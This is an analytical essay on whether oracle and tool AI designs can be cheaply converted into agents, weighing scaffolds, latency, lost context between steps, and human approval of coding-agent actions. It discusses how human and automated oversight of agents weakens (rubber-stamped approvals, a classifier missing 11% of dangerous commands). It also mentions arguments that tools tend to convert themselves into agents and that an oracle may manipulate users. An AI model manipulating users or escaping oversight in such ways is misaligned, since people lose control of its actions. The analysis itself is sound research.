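# The costs of converting between oracle, tool and agent AI designs

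## Oracles, tools and agents, and the claim that each can be turned into another

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) safety distinguish between oracles, which answer questions, tools, which work out options for a person to choose from, and agents, which act on their own. They have argued for nearly twenty years over which would be wisest to build. An oracle or a tool looks safer than an agent because a person decides what to do with its output. A common reply is that the choice hardly matters, because anyone with a good oracle can turn it into an agent with a little extra code, and anyone with an agent can tell it to only answer questions.

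The reply matters for policy as well as engineering. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues for preventing the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and building other kinds of AI instead. If an afternoon's programming can turn a permitted design into a forbidden one, a rule about designs adds little safety. If the change takes years, or leaves a system that is always clumsier than one built to act, the rule could remain effective for a good while, though developers would also give up more by obeying it.

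### The designs

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. If a traveller asks how long the drive to the airport will take by the motorway, an oracle answers "fifty minutes". A tool computes several routes, displays them with their times and tolls, and leaves the traveller to pick one and drive it. An agent drives the car, choosing and carrying out actions towards a goal over many steps, in this case thousands of small corrections to steering and speed.

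The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary, divides AI systems that act into genies and sovereigns. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, like a car that drives to the airport when told to and parks. A sovereign pursues open-ended aims, like a car responsible for getting a family wherever its members need to be, which sets out without being asked. Despite the grand name, an AI with an ordinary office job would count as a sovereign, as Grace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book.

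A predictor is a model trained to give probabilities for what comes next or what is true, with no goal built in. It might, for example, use the traffic so far to put a probability on each possible arrival time. Large language models start out as predictors of text.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. One reader in Grace's group classed satellite-navigation assistants as genies and self-driving cars as sovereigns, but by the definitions above the first are tools and the second are usually genies. Grace suggests that the categories reflect differences in how far a system acts on a set of preferences and how much say people continue to have in what it does. The two are rough substitutes, since a machine that a person directs closely has less need to direct itself. Converting a navigation assistant into a system that works without a traveller to read the map and turn the wheel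 therefore requires something else to do the traveller's share of the directing.

The debate began before any system fit the labels well. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) was already answering people who kept reinventing the oracle, and argued that even a system that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. The LessWrong wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits Bostrom with the name. Holden Karnofsky defended tools in 2012, Bostrom's book followed in 2014, and Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that general ability might come from many separate services rather than one agent. Quillette (2024) classes ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, as an oracle, and the custom versions released a year later, which users could link to actions, as genies. Adding actions was a conversion of sorts, but the year between the launches reflects OpenAI's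 release schedule as much as the work involved. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still discusses non-agentic proposals, such as a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations without acting on its environment, but expects the most impactful systems to be fully autonomous agents.

### One calculation, two endings

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on making AI agents safe, for neglecting tools. His example was Google Maps. As he understood it, the software considers possible routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the result changes a setting and looks again. In the passage reprinted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he boils the difference between tool and agent down to two short programs. Both begin in the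 same way: calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. In symbols,

A* = argmax over a of P(a, D),

where "argmax" means the action with the highest score. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user: what A* is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions scored well. The agent executes A*.

For the airport trip, D is the map and the current traffic, P might be the negative of the expected travel time, and A* is "take the motorway and leave at junction 4". Google Maps displays that instruction to the driver, while a self-driving car follows it.

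Described this way, conversion seems to take almost no work. In an earlier exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, Karnofsky had sketched the tool as a few lines of code that go through the possible actions, predict and score the outcome of each, and report the action with the highest score. Changing "report" to "execute" in the last line turns the tool into an agent. The predicting and scoring, which contain all the intelligence, stay the same. One reader of the 2012 text replied with a parody in which the program finds its best plan for peace on earth, reports it, and invites the user to press Enter. That program still meets the literal definition of a tool.

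Karnofsky found the same fact encouraging, because programmers can choose the safer second step wherever they can separate it from the first. He thought nearly all existing software allowed this. Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, acted as an agent on television but could instead have listed its candidate answers with their scores. Other readers immediately objected that anyone with the technology for a general-purpose tool also has the technology for a general-purpose agent, and that demand for agents will be no smaller than it is now.

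Both lessons hold only if the steps can be separated, and Karnofsky said he was not highly confident that intelligence always works that way. He allowed that some routes to general AI, such as a black-box emulation of a human mind, might have no tool mode. A learned driving policy, meaning a rule that gives an action directly for each situation, raises a similar difficulty. A network that maps camera images straight to steering angles produces no list of scored options to inspect.

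The account also treats the data set D as fixed. When more data would help, Karnofsky's tool displays a suggestion for collecting it, and a person decides whether to do so. A self-driving car can't wait for that decision, because D changes with every metre of road. Replacing "display" with "execute" yields only one action, but driving to an airport takes many, each chosen based on the result of the last.

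### The scaffold

The repetition comes from a scaffold, which is ordinary code that sends questions to a model, carries out its answers and feeds back the results. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) formalises this and defines an oracle as agentic if it has at least one of two capabilities. The first is autonomous control, which means breaking a goal into parts, posing intermediate questions, revising the plan and deciding when to stop. The second is access to an environment, which a modeller has to describe by its states, the available observations and actions, a score function, and a rule for how actions change the state. With access, the system can inspect the state, act, verify the outcome, update and repeat.

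Suppose the traveller's oracle can answer any question about driving. The scaffold reads the camera and position sensor, then writes a question asking what steering angle and speed should come next, given the scene and the destination. The oracle returns two numbers, which the scaffold sends to the motors. The scaffold waits a fraction of a second, reads the sensors again, checks whether the car moved as expected, and writes the next question. Its code contains no knowledge of driving. The wording of the question specifies the goal, and the loop keeps the system working towards it.

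An oracle that plans its own sub-questions counts as agentic on this definition, even if it has no access to the outside world and the user sees only an answer. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in 2008. An oracle good enough to be worth converting into an agent may contain a good deal of goal-directed machinery before anyone adds a scaffold.

### The argument in premises

The claim that the designs are interconvertible can now be set out in full:

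1. A good enough answerer can say which of the available actions best serves a given goal.
2. A loop can execute that action and report the result back to the answerer.
3. The loop costs little beside the intelligence.
4. So the choice of design limits neither what a system can do nor the risk it carries.

In his tenth chapter, Bostrom comes close to claiming that each design can be turned into another. He writes that an oracle could stand in for a genie if its owner asked it for the easiest way to get a command carried out. The oracle might reply with step-by-step instructions, "or it could even output the source code for a genie". He concludes that the real difference between oracles, genies and sovereigns does not lie in "the ultimate capabilities that they would unlock". Grace writes that the designs could all emulate one another "more or less".

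The word "ultimate" leaves out how long the work takes and how well it goes in the meantime. Bostrom mentions "convenience and speed of operation", and supposes that if safety were the only other consideration, the initial differences would be small enough for the gains in safety to outweigh them, but he doesn't measure them. He disagrees with the conclusion when it comes to risk, because he thinks each design has its own precautions. People can box an oracle by confining it to one narrow channel to the outside world, but a genie is harder to box and a sovereign is impossible to box. Someone could therefore accept the first three premises and still prefer an oracle, as long as nobody builds the loop.

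The remark about source code also conflates two meanings of conversion. It could mean putting an oracle inside a scaffold, where every action waits on one of the oracle's answers, or having the oracle write a genie that then runs without it. The second may well be possible, but that is no evidence that the loop in premises 2 and 3 requires few resources.

Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool is a uniquely capable resource for its owner, so the best plan for almost any goal may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. If so, the tool would do much of the work of converting itself. Armstrong calls the argument "somewhat weaker" than a related one about other systems. He told a sceptical reader that he could build a toy case where it holds, but that how far it applies in the real world was still to be worked out.

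Conversion in the other direction seems easier still. A genie whose only commands are questions is, for practical purposes, an oracle, and *Oracle*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, defines oracles as a subtype of genies. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which mainly argues that agents will outcompete tools, says it is trivial to prove that an agent can reduce itself to a tool by taking no action except communication. This proof does not show that an agent told only to answer questions will do nothing else.

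### What the objections deny

Premise 1 is doubtful if the answerer is basically a predictor. Driving records show that hard braking often comes just before a crash, so a model of those records may give a high probability of a crash when a car brakes. The traveller needs the probability of a crash if the car brakes now, whatever the usual reasons for braking. This is the probability under an intervention, an action set from outside the modelled process and written do(a). P(crash | do(brake)) can differ widely from P(crash | brake). The premise is also doubtful for planning, because the best next action may depend on a long sequence of later ones, and a model that is good at predicting what usually follows may be poor at searching through such sequences.

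The objection to premise 2 is that turning an oracle into an agent loses information. The oracle receives only what the scaffold writes into the question, and the motors receive only what fits into the answer. Similarly, Drexler's services, which each do one task well, may not readily combine into one agent.

Delay counts against premise 3. In 2008, a reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that a machine that only gives advice keeps people in the loop, which is a very slow way to deal with the world. Grace shows that the delay depends heavily on how many steps involve a person. Checking in with an AI once a day would hardly be a burden, but a person who had to understand every decision the AI made about its own internal resources would slow it down badly.

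Others grant the premises but dispute that the conclusion follows. A converted system might do everything an agent does, a little more slowly or expensively, and still lose to the agent wherever the two compete. Grace asks how well genies would prosper in a world with many sovereigns. On risk, the conclusion can also fail in the opposite direction, because an oracle may be less safe than its label suggests even before anyone converts it. *From AGI to ASI* warns that even an oracle whose sole goal is to minimise its future prediction error has an implicit incentive to manipulate users into asking questions with more predictable answers.

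### Three kinds of conversion cost

The claim that conversion costs little can refer to several kinds of cost. Some costs are one-off, such as writing and testing the scaffold. Others recur, because the scaffold uses money and time each time it consults the model. There may also be a shortfall in results that remains however much the owner spends on running the converted system.

If the one-off cost is F, each step costs c, and the system makes N trips of n steps each, the average cost of a trip is

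F/N + n × c.

The first term shrinks as the number of trips grows, but the second does not. For example, if a scaffold cost a million dollars, it would add one dollar to each of a million trips. If the car consulted its oracle ten times a second on a fifty-minute trip, it would make 30,000 queries, which at a tenth of a cent each would add thirty dollars to that trip. So even if a scaffold is easy to write, as the one-line swap suggests, that is weak support for premise 3.

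A shortfall is harder to define, because retraining can remove it. If the scaffold's description of the scene cannot represent ice on the road, more queries about that description will not reveal the ice, and the converted car will keep skidding where a car built for the job slows down. But an engineer could retrain the oracle on raw video, which would replace the shortfall with a one-off cost. Enough retraining might remove almost any shortfall, but by then little of the original oracle would be left and the engineer would in effect have built an agent. A fair test of the interconvertibility claim therefore has to state how much retraining it allows.

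Under this division, delay is a cost per step. Lost information and ignorance of interventions may cause a shortfall. Planning could add to the cost of every step, if the system searches when it answers, or to the one-off cost, if it is trained further.

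## The time added when answers must be turned into actions

A car that queries an oracle for every steering movement can lose time in three places. The model takes time to compute an answer, and the scaffold takes time to send the question and turn the answer into a motor command. If the owner runs the system as a tool, a person also needs time to read and approve each proposal.

Converting an oracle into an agent causes only some of this delay, namely the scaffold's round trip and the wait for human approval. An agent built on the same model would need the same computation, so the model's thinking time is part of the added delay only where the agent's builders could have trained a faster model.

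In *StreamDecisionBench*, Lin and Wang (2026) measured a typical delay between question and answer of 2.35 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 0.23 seconds for Jev, a commercial model built for quick decisions. Both figures include the time taken to send data back and forth. A car at 110 kilometres an hour travels about 72 metres in 2.35 seconds and 7 metres in 0.23 seconds. If a passenger took half a minute to read and approve each steering command, the car would travel more than 900 metres before each one took effect.

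### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the gain from speeding up one part of a process:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the original time that the improved part takes, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Even if s is infinite, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p).

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies the law to a person overseeing a trading algorithm. If the person accounts for half the delay in each decision, p for the algorithm is 0.5, and improving the algorithm can make the whole loop at most twice as fast. A rival firm with no overseer does not have this limit.

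The effect is larger when a task has many short steps. Suppose a coding agent needs 200 steps at 2 seconds each, or 400 seconds in all. If a person spends 30 seconds approving each step, the task takes 200 × 32 = 6,400 seconds, 16 times as long. If a new model then cuts each step to 0.2 seconds, the task takes 6,040 seconds with approval and 40 without it, so the ratio rises from 16 to 151.

The reviewer adds the same 100 minutes in both cases. The ratio matters to someone racing an unsupervised competitor, though it may not matter to someone who just wants the work done by the evening. Running several agents in parallel doesn't help, because a reviewer who needs 30 seconds per step can approve only 120 steps an hour, however many agents are waiting. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for the AI company Anthropic, describes this bottleneck among users of its coding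 agent, Claude Code, once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

### When the world does not wait

A half-minute delay in approving a coding agent's work does not make the work any worse if nobody else is editing the files. In driving, however, a late answer may be wrong by the time it arrives because the scene has changed.

Lin and Wang give a formula for the loss. Suppose an oracle always answers correctly, but every answer takes effect L seconds late. Over a period of T seconds, the right action stays the same for a while, changes, stays the same again, and so on, making K stretches in all. As long as every stretch lasts longer than L, the share of time in which the system does the right thing is

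1 − K × L/T.

If two minutes of driving contain 12 such stretches, a 2-second delay in each takes up 24 of the 120 seconds, so even an oracle that always answers correctly leads to the right action only 80% of the time. Doubling either the delay or the rate of change doubles the time lost.

Lin and Wang's benchmark measures this in eight scripted scenarios. In one, software has to pause a call recording while a customer reads out card details, and the last answer stays in force until a new one replaces it. Updates came between half a second and eight seconds apart. Astra made the right decision 99.9% of the time when delay was ignored, but when delay was counted, the right decision was in force only 49.5% of the time on average. Jev judged only 62.4% of cases correctly, but its score with delay included was 58.5%. Jev's lead depends on the shortest intervals. When updates came every eight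 seconds, Astra scored 87.5% and Jev 61.6%.

*Gaia2* (2026) tests models on a simulated smartphone. In one timed task, the model asks colleagues who should order a cab, and has to order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had the best overall score when set to reason at length, but it scored 0% on the timed tasks. It scored 34.4% when its thinking time was not counted, so delay explains only some of its failures. Some of the timed tasks also require several actions at once, which the scaffold could not perform. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 scored 5.2% on the timed tasks, but its score on tasks that required a long series of actions and had no deadline fell from 69.2% to 31.9%.

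Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, found that the fastest model does not necessarily win. They ran open models of several sizes in a trading simulation based on one day's prices for Nvidia and Amazon shares, in which quicker responses got better prices. They also sped the models up by storing more of their internal numbers at lower precision, which makes the answers worse.

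| Model | Delay (milliseconds) | Daily yield |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 1,302 | 17.20% |
| 14 billion, 8-bit | 801 | 23.14% |
| 14 billion, a fifth of layers at 4-bit | 713 | 26.52% |
| 14 billion, two fifths of layers at 4-bit | 623 | 12.93% |
| 7 billion, 8-bit | 394 | −12.94% |

In trading, answering faster helped until it led to worse decisions, and the smaller model lost money even though it answered sooner. Speed mattered more in the video game *Street Fighter*, where a model with 3 billion parameters won most often, answering in 195 milliseconds, while one with 1.5 billion answered in 142 and did poorly. The game accepts only about five actions a second, so answering in less than 200 milliseconds gives no advantage. The trading figures are weaker evidence, because the researchers chose how fast prices worsen with delay, and a yield of 26% in a day does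 not resemble a real market.

### Scaffolds and training under time pressure

One remedy is to run a slow model and a fast one together. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, using three games that continued whether or not the player had chosen a move. They measured time in tokens, the word fragments that a language model generates one after another. A planning agent that reasoned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 with 32,000 tokens per move and 0.05 with 4,000. A reactive agent that always answered in time scored 0.89 on easy games and 0.15 on hard ones.

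The combined system let the fast model read the slow one's unfinished reasoning. It scored 0.58 under the highest time pressure and 0.50 on the hardest games, so its score fell much less than either agent's did alone. It also beat both agents when the researchers used a real clock, but they let the games advance only once every six minutes, far too slowly for a task like driving, to give the models time to generate 8,000 tokens.

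Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, asked whether such a scaffold can make up for training a model in games that pause for each move. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on paused versions of Frogger and Snake. Under the highest time pressure, when the game advanced every 50 tokens, the model's reward was at least 97% lower than at a gentler pace. The scaffold designed by Wen and colleagues reduced this loss to 60% on familiar tasks, but it also lowered the model's score when there was plenty of time.

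Retraining worked much better. The researchers trained the same starting model in games that kept running while it reasoned, showed it each new state as it occurred, and gradually raised the speed. This version lost only 18% on familiar tasks and 31% on unfamiliar ones. In Snake at the highest speed, the score on familiar tasks rose from 0.02 to 0.85.

This replaces the time added at every step with a single period of training. The training was modest here, at 640 steps on two graphics processors, but the model was small and the games were simple. It also produced a model trained to act in a particular kind of world, which is an agent by most definitions. The result is therefore poor support for the claim that an afternoon's programming can turn any good oracle into a good agent.

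### How often people approve actions

Coding agents provide the best data on human delay because millions of people now choose between approving each action and letting the system run. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, which at the time required approval for each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

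Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work to when it stops, typically 45 seconds.) Experienced users seem to have switched from approving each action beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in, which adds no time unless something goes wrong.

Anthropic found a similar pattern among developers who built their own agents on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. One explanation it offers is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, as the 200-step example suggests. Another is that experienced users, who grant more independence anyway, do more of the complex work.

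By the summer of 2026, users who were still asked to approve actions did so almost automatically. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of requests to perform a single action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. From 14 August, Anthropic made software, rather than the user, the default reviewer of each action in new sessions on most of its individual and team plans.

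A high approval rate might only mean that most actions are harmless. To test this, Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent and, partway through, saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users would, and Anthropic published the results to justify removing the requests. But the decline fits earlier research. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, cites findings that people paid less and less attention to repeated warnings.

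The 30 seconds per approval in the earlier example is therefore the time needed for careful reading. Someone who clicks "yes" after one second adds only 200 seconds to the 200-step task, but provides little of the safety that made a tool attractive. Measurements of how much human approval slows an agent will understate the delay from real oversight if most people in the sample approve steps without reading them.

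### Tactical speed and strategic quality

Drexler accepts that competition will push people to hand over to AI what he calls tactical actions, such as guiding missiles or trading shares at high speed. He denies that the same holds for strategy, because a strategic plan guides actions over a long period, so its quality matters more than how quickly it is chosen. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from.

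A strategy developed slowly can still include rapid responses. The United States has planned and revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and that strategy allows for a swift and overwhelming counterstrike. If time is short, a leader could choose by instinct from a list of good options. Drexler thinks events will rarely require a strategy to change faster than humans can change it, and he expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority.

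The arithmetic supports him where the distinction holds, because the human time is then spent only once, or nearly so. Half an hour spent choosing a strategy that governs 10,000 fast steps adds less than a fifth of a second to each.

The difficulty comes with strategic decisions that must be made quickly. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* uses the American trading firm Knight Capital to show how hard it is for people to intervene in a loop built for speed. In August 2012, faulty software sent out a flood of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Each order was tactical, but the decision whether to stop trading was strategic because the firm's survival depended on it, and staff had only minutes to work out what was wrong.

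Drexler's approach could have helped. Managers could have decided months earlier that the system must halt once its losses passed a limit, and 45 minutes is plenty of time to choose "stop" from a menu. But an automatic halt gives software control over a decision that may be very expensive if the alarm is false, and a menu is useful only once somebody realises that it is time to choose. Choosing responses in advance removes the time needed to weigh them, but people still need time to understand the situation. In the nuclear example, planners can settle the response to an attack years ahead, but someone must still judge within minutes whether a warning is real.

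So the reply covers a large class of decisions, probably including most of those people now call strategic. How much it leaves out depends on how often a crisis requires fast diagnosis, and Drexler gives his judgement of how often that happens but no evidence.

### Ways to reduce the delay

People who oversee coding agents already use something like Drexler's approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers decide on permissions, cites interviews in which developers described four forms of oversight: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the results. None of these requires the agent to stop at every step.

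The smallest change is to approve steps in batches. If a person reviews the 200-step task in ten batches and spends two minutes on each, the task takes 1,600 seconds instead of 6,400. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for a single decision on an abstract plan. If that decision took five minutes, the task would take 700 seconds.

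People seem to engage with plans. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw, compared with 3% of single actions, although a user may reject a plan just because another approach looks better. But people see less detail when they review a plan than when they review each action. A reviewer may approve a plan to delete old files before anyone knows which files the agent will find or what command it will use.

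Standing permissions remove the wait for the actions they cover. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without asking for approval. Many of these rules would allow almost anything, since permission to run any Python program allows whatever such a program can do. A narrow rule would be safer but would interrupt the user more often.

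An automatic check can judge each action separately while adding little time. In Anthropic's study it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that this is better than constantly asking people to confirm actions, but points out that the remaining 11% would still go ahead. A system that acts on other software's approval is also no longer a tool in the sense of a system whose actions a person chooses.

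If even a software check is too slow, the owner can use the oracle to produce a small, fast policy and let the policy act. Wen and colleagues tested a version of this in which the slow model wrote a program that chose the moves. The program helped in a road-crossing game with a simple solution, but did worse than choosing moves directly in Snake and in a cooking game where success depends on guessing what a partner will do.

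Policies that act without reasoning also seem to adapt less well. When Schneider and colleagues trained their model to output moves alone, time pressure had no effect on it, but its reward was 28% lower on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones. For the methods that reasoned, the drop was at most 10%. A person overseeing a policy that acts without reasoning can inspect its record afterwards, but has no proposal to read before it moves.

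Keeping the slow model as a corrector recovers some of the lost quality. Lin and Wang combined recorded answers from fast and slow models, and the best pair used Astra to correct a fast decision model from the company Perplexity. With this pair, the right decision was in effect 69.5% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the fast model alone.

Corrections from a slower model need a rule about timing, because a correction that fits an earlier situation may arrive late and replace a newer answer that fits the current one. With updates every second, Jev scored 56.7% alone but 49.4% when a slower model could overwrite its newer answers. Even with a rule to prevent this, the best pair of models left a wrong or outdated decision in force almost a third of the time.

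## Information lost between one step and the next

Even a fast system can give bad answers if it loses information between steps. A large language model retains nothing from one call to the next unless the system around it is set up to preserve it. When a scaffold uses the model as an oracle, each answer depends on the model's training and on what the scaffold includes in the question. The scaffold has only the text of earlier answers and any results it collected itself, so anything the model worked out but left out of its answer is lost.

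Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice, and a simple scaffold asks an oracle ten questions to find the fault. With each question, the scaffold sends only the original complaint and the latest result.

At step 1 the oracle considers three possible causes of the fault: a payment button that customers can press twice, a program that resends the payment when the bank is slow to reply, and duplicate rows in the database. It answers "inspect the button". At step 2 the inspection shows that the button switches itself off after one press, which rules it out. At step 3 the oracle estimates a 60% chance that the resending program is at fault and a 40% chance that the database is, but it answers only "look at the resending code". The question at step 4 then refers to "the resending fault" as if it were proven. At step 5 the oracle advises recording every request to the bank before changing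 anything, because the fault appears only on busy nights. Steps 6 and 7 set up the recording. At step 8 a fresh call to the oracle finds the recording code with no explanation and advises deleting it as clutter. At step 9 the oracle makes a new list of possible causes with the button at the top, and at step 10 the scaffold inspects the button again.

The scaffold failed to pass on a rejected hypothesis, a degree of confidence and the reason for a choice. A better scaffold would ask the oracle for notes, but then something has to decide what the notes should contain. The same decision arises in agents built on language models, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, repairs a file and runs the tests, and the long test output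 forces it to summarise its history. If the summary keeps the repair but drops the test failures, the agent may never finish the job. Conversion is therefore responsible only for losing information that an agent built on the same model would have kept.

### The data processing inequality

A theorem from information theory limits what a later step can recover. Mutual information, written I(X;Y) and measured in bits, is the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If X affects Z only through Y, a chain written X → Y → Z, then

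I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

X is everything the oracle has worked out so far, Y is the next question the scaffold writes, and Z is the answer. No processing of Y, including the processing that produces Z, can yield more information about X than Y already contains.

Suppose that by step 7 each of the shop's three suspects is either cleared or still open, and all eight combinations are equally likely. The full record then contains three bits about the suspects. If the scaffold notes only whether the button is cleared, the next question contains only one of those bits, and even a perfect model's answer cannot reflect the other two.

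The theorem does not show that the other two bits matter. If the only decision left is whether to inspect the button, one bit is enough. In general, if D is the best next action, a summary Y of X keeps everything relevant to D when I(D;Y) = I(D;X), even if it discards most of X. For example, someone who takes over a chess game needs the position and a few facts, such as whether the king has moved, but not the order of the earlier moves.

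The inequality also applies only while there is no second route from X to Z. If the oracle can test the button again, or open a file that contains the old result, it can recover information missing from the question. This takes extra work at each step, but the information is not permanently lost.

In practice, whoever writes a summary has to guess what later decisions will need. *Context Compaction Theory* gives the example of an agent that lists the outside software packages a program uses. A user may later ask whether any of them is on a particular list of packages with known security flaws. A summary that lets the agent answer every such question correctly has to be roughly as long as the original list. *KVMem* (2026), a paper on memory for agents, describes two histories that produce the same summary. A model that sees only the summary can't tell which history happened, so if the two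 call for different actions, it will choose the wrong action for at least one of them.

### Measurements of summarised histories

Tirmazi and colleagues tested how much information a commercial summariser keeps. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses, had Anthropic's service summarise the conversation, and then asked 200 times whether a particular address was on the list. The summary instructions stated what the later questions would be. In three runs, the model got between 50.5% and 55.5% of the questions wrong, about as many as by guessing. With the full list in view, it got 2% wrong. Some loss was unavoidable because the summaries came to about 14,000 bits, less than one bit per address. But a Bloom filter, a standard data structure for storing such lists compactly, would have got only about a third wrong at the same size.

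Software work seems much easier to summarise than an arbitrary list, which is about the hardest thing to summarise. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) tested an arrangement very close to an oracle in a scaffold. On each call, the model receives the task and a written description of the work so far, takes one action, sees the result and rewrites the description. The scaffold then discards everything else. On 500 real software faults and 89 command-line tasks, they compared this with keeping the full history and with summarising only when the history passed a set length.

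| Model and tasks | Full history | One action per call | Occasional summaries (best setting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, software faults | 70.0% | 70.2% | 74.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, command line | 47.2% | 51.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, software faults | 84.4% | 82.4% | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, command line | 87.6% | 84.3% | 88.8% |

The largest loss from starting afresh after every action is 3.3 points, or three tasks out of 89. The last column shows the best of four settings, so its scores look better than they should. Such a small loss is strong evidence against a large shortfall, at least when the model writes its own notes.

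Coding also has an advantage that other work may lack, because edited files stay edited between calls. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a test of summaries in long tasks, found that as the work went on and the summaries had to cover more history, performance fell on search tasks but rose on coding tasks. It suggests that this is partly because of where progress is stored. A programmer who forgets making a change can find it in the file, but a researcher who forgets why a source was unreliable may have no record of the reason.

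Summarising a summary can only lose more information, and Codex shows users a warning that repeated summaries can make it less accurate. *CliffCompaction* (2026) avoids this by discarding everything before the previous summary. The method still works in coding sessions of millions of tokens, apparently because what the agent learned early on is still reflected in its later behaviour.

### Instructions given over several turns

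Keeping the whole record does not guarantee that a model will use it well. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions into pieces. One was an arithmetic problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks when the boy will be ready, and gives the target and the rates of making and melting in later messages. The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each version, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

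The models scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it whole. Listing all the pieces in one message preserved 95% of the original score, so rewording explains little of the drop. The models tended to propose a full answer before they had all the facts, and then to rely on it when new facts arrived. Their better runs scored only 16% lower than their better runs with the whole instruction, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled.

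The model had every piece in its input by the last turn, so the data processing inequality can't explain the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026), which tries to train smaller models to avoid the problem, treats the score with all the pieces in one message as the ceiling, because one message and several turns carry the same information. This weakens the claim that oracles do worse because they forget. An agent that keeps its whole conversation has the problem too, whereas a scaffold can gather the pieces and give them to a fresh oracle in one message.

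Figures for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, support this reading. On four of the tasks, it scored 59.1 out of 100 when it received the instruction in pieces, and 65.3 when the user repeated all the earlier pieces at every turn. Restating everything once at the end raised the score to 76.6, and giving the same list at the start of a new conversation raised it to 90.9. The final message contained the same facts in these last two cases, so the model's own earlier replies probably caused the difference of about 14 points.

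The problem is milder in newer models. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports an update by Laban's team in which the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, and to 10–20% for some models on Python programming. The team advises having the model summarise all the requests, then starting a new conversation from the summary.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the experiment on five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loss ranged from 0.137 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B, a small open model. They then replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the last answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected the answer in 303 of 595 failed conversations but made it wrong in 195 of 1,329 successful ones. The average score over all tasks rose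 only from 0.550 to 0.577, and scores on coding fell. A scaffold will therefore get some answers wrong unnecessarily whether it always discards old answers or always keeps them, and nobody yet has a reliable rule for telling in advance which ones to keep.

### Passing internal states instead of text

Text may also be a poor medium for the information the scaffold does pass on. As a language model reads, it stores internal values for each token in a key-value cache, which it uses when it writes. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a network that converts one model's cache into a form another model can use. They gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters help from each of three other models on four multiple-choice tests. It scored about 3 to 5 points higher with their caches than with their written advice, and answered 2.5 times faster on average. In one pairing, writing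 the advice took 1,312 milliseconds, while merging the caches took 90.

The gain in speed is easy to explain, but the gain in accuracy may not come from better communication. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) points out that higher accuracy alone does not show that one model passed information to another. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) compared real messages with changes that carried no information about the answer, such as moving the answer options down one place or supplying a message about a different question. It measured how many more questions the receiver would get right if someone always picked the better of its two answers, one given with the message or change and one without. After matching for the number of answers altered, the empty changes gained more than cache messages in four of seven test sets, but less than text messages in all seven.

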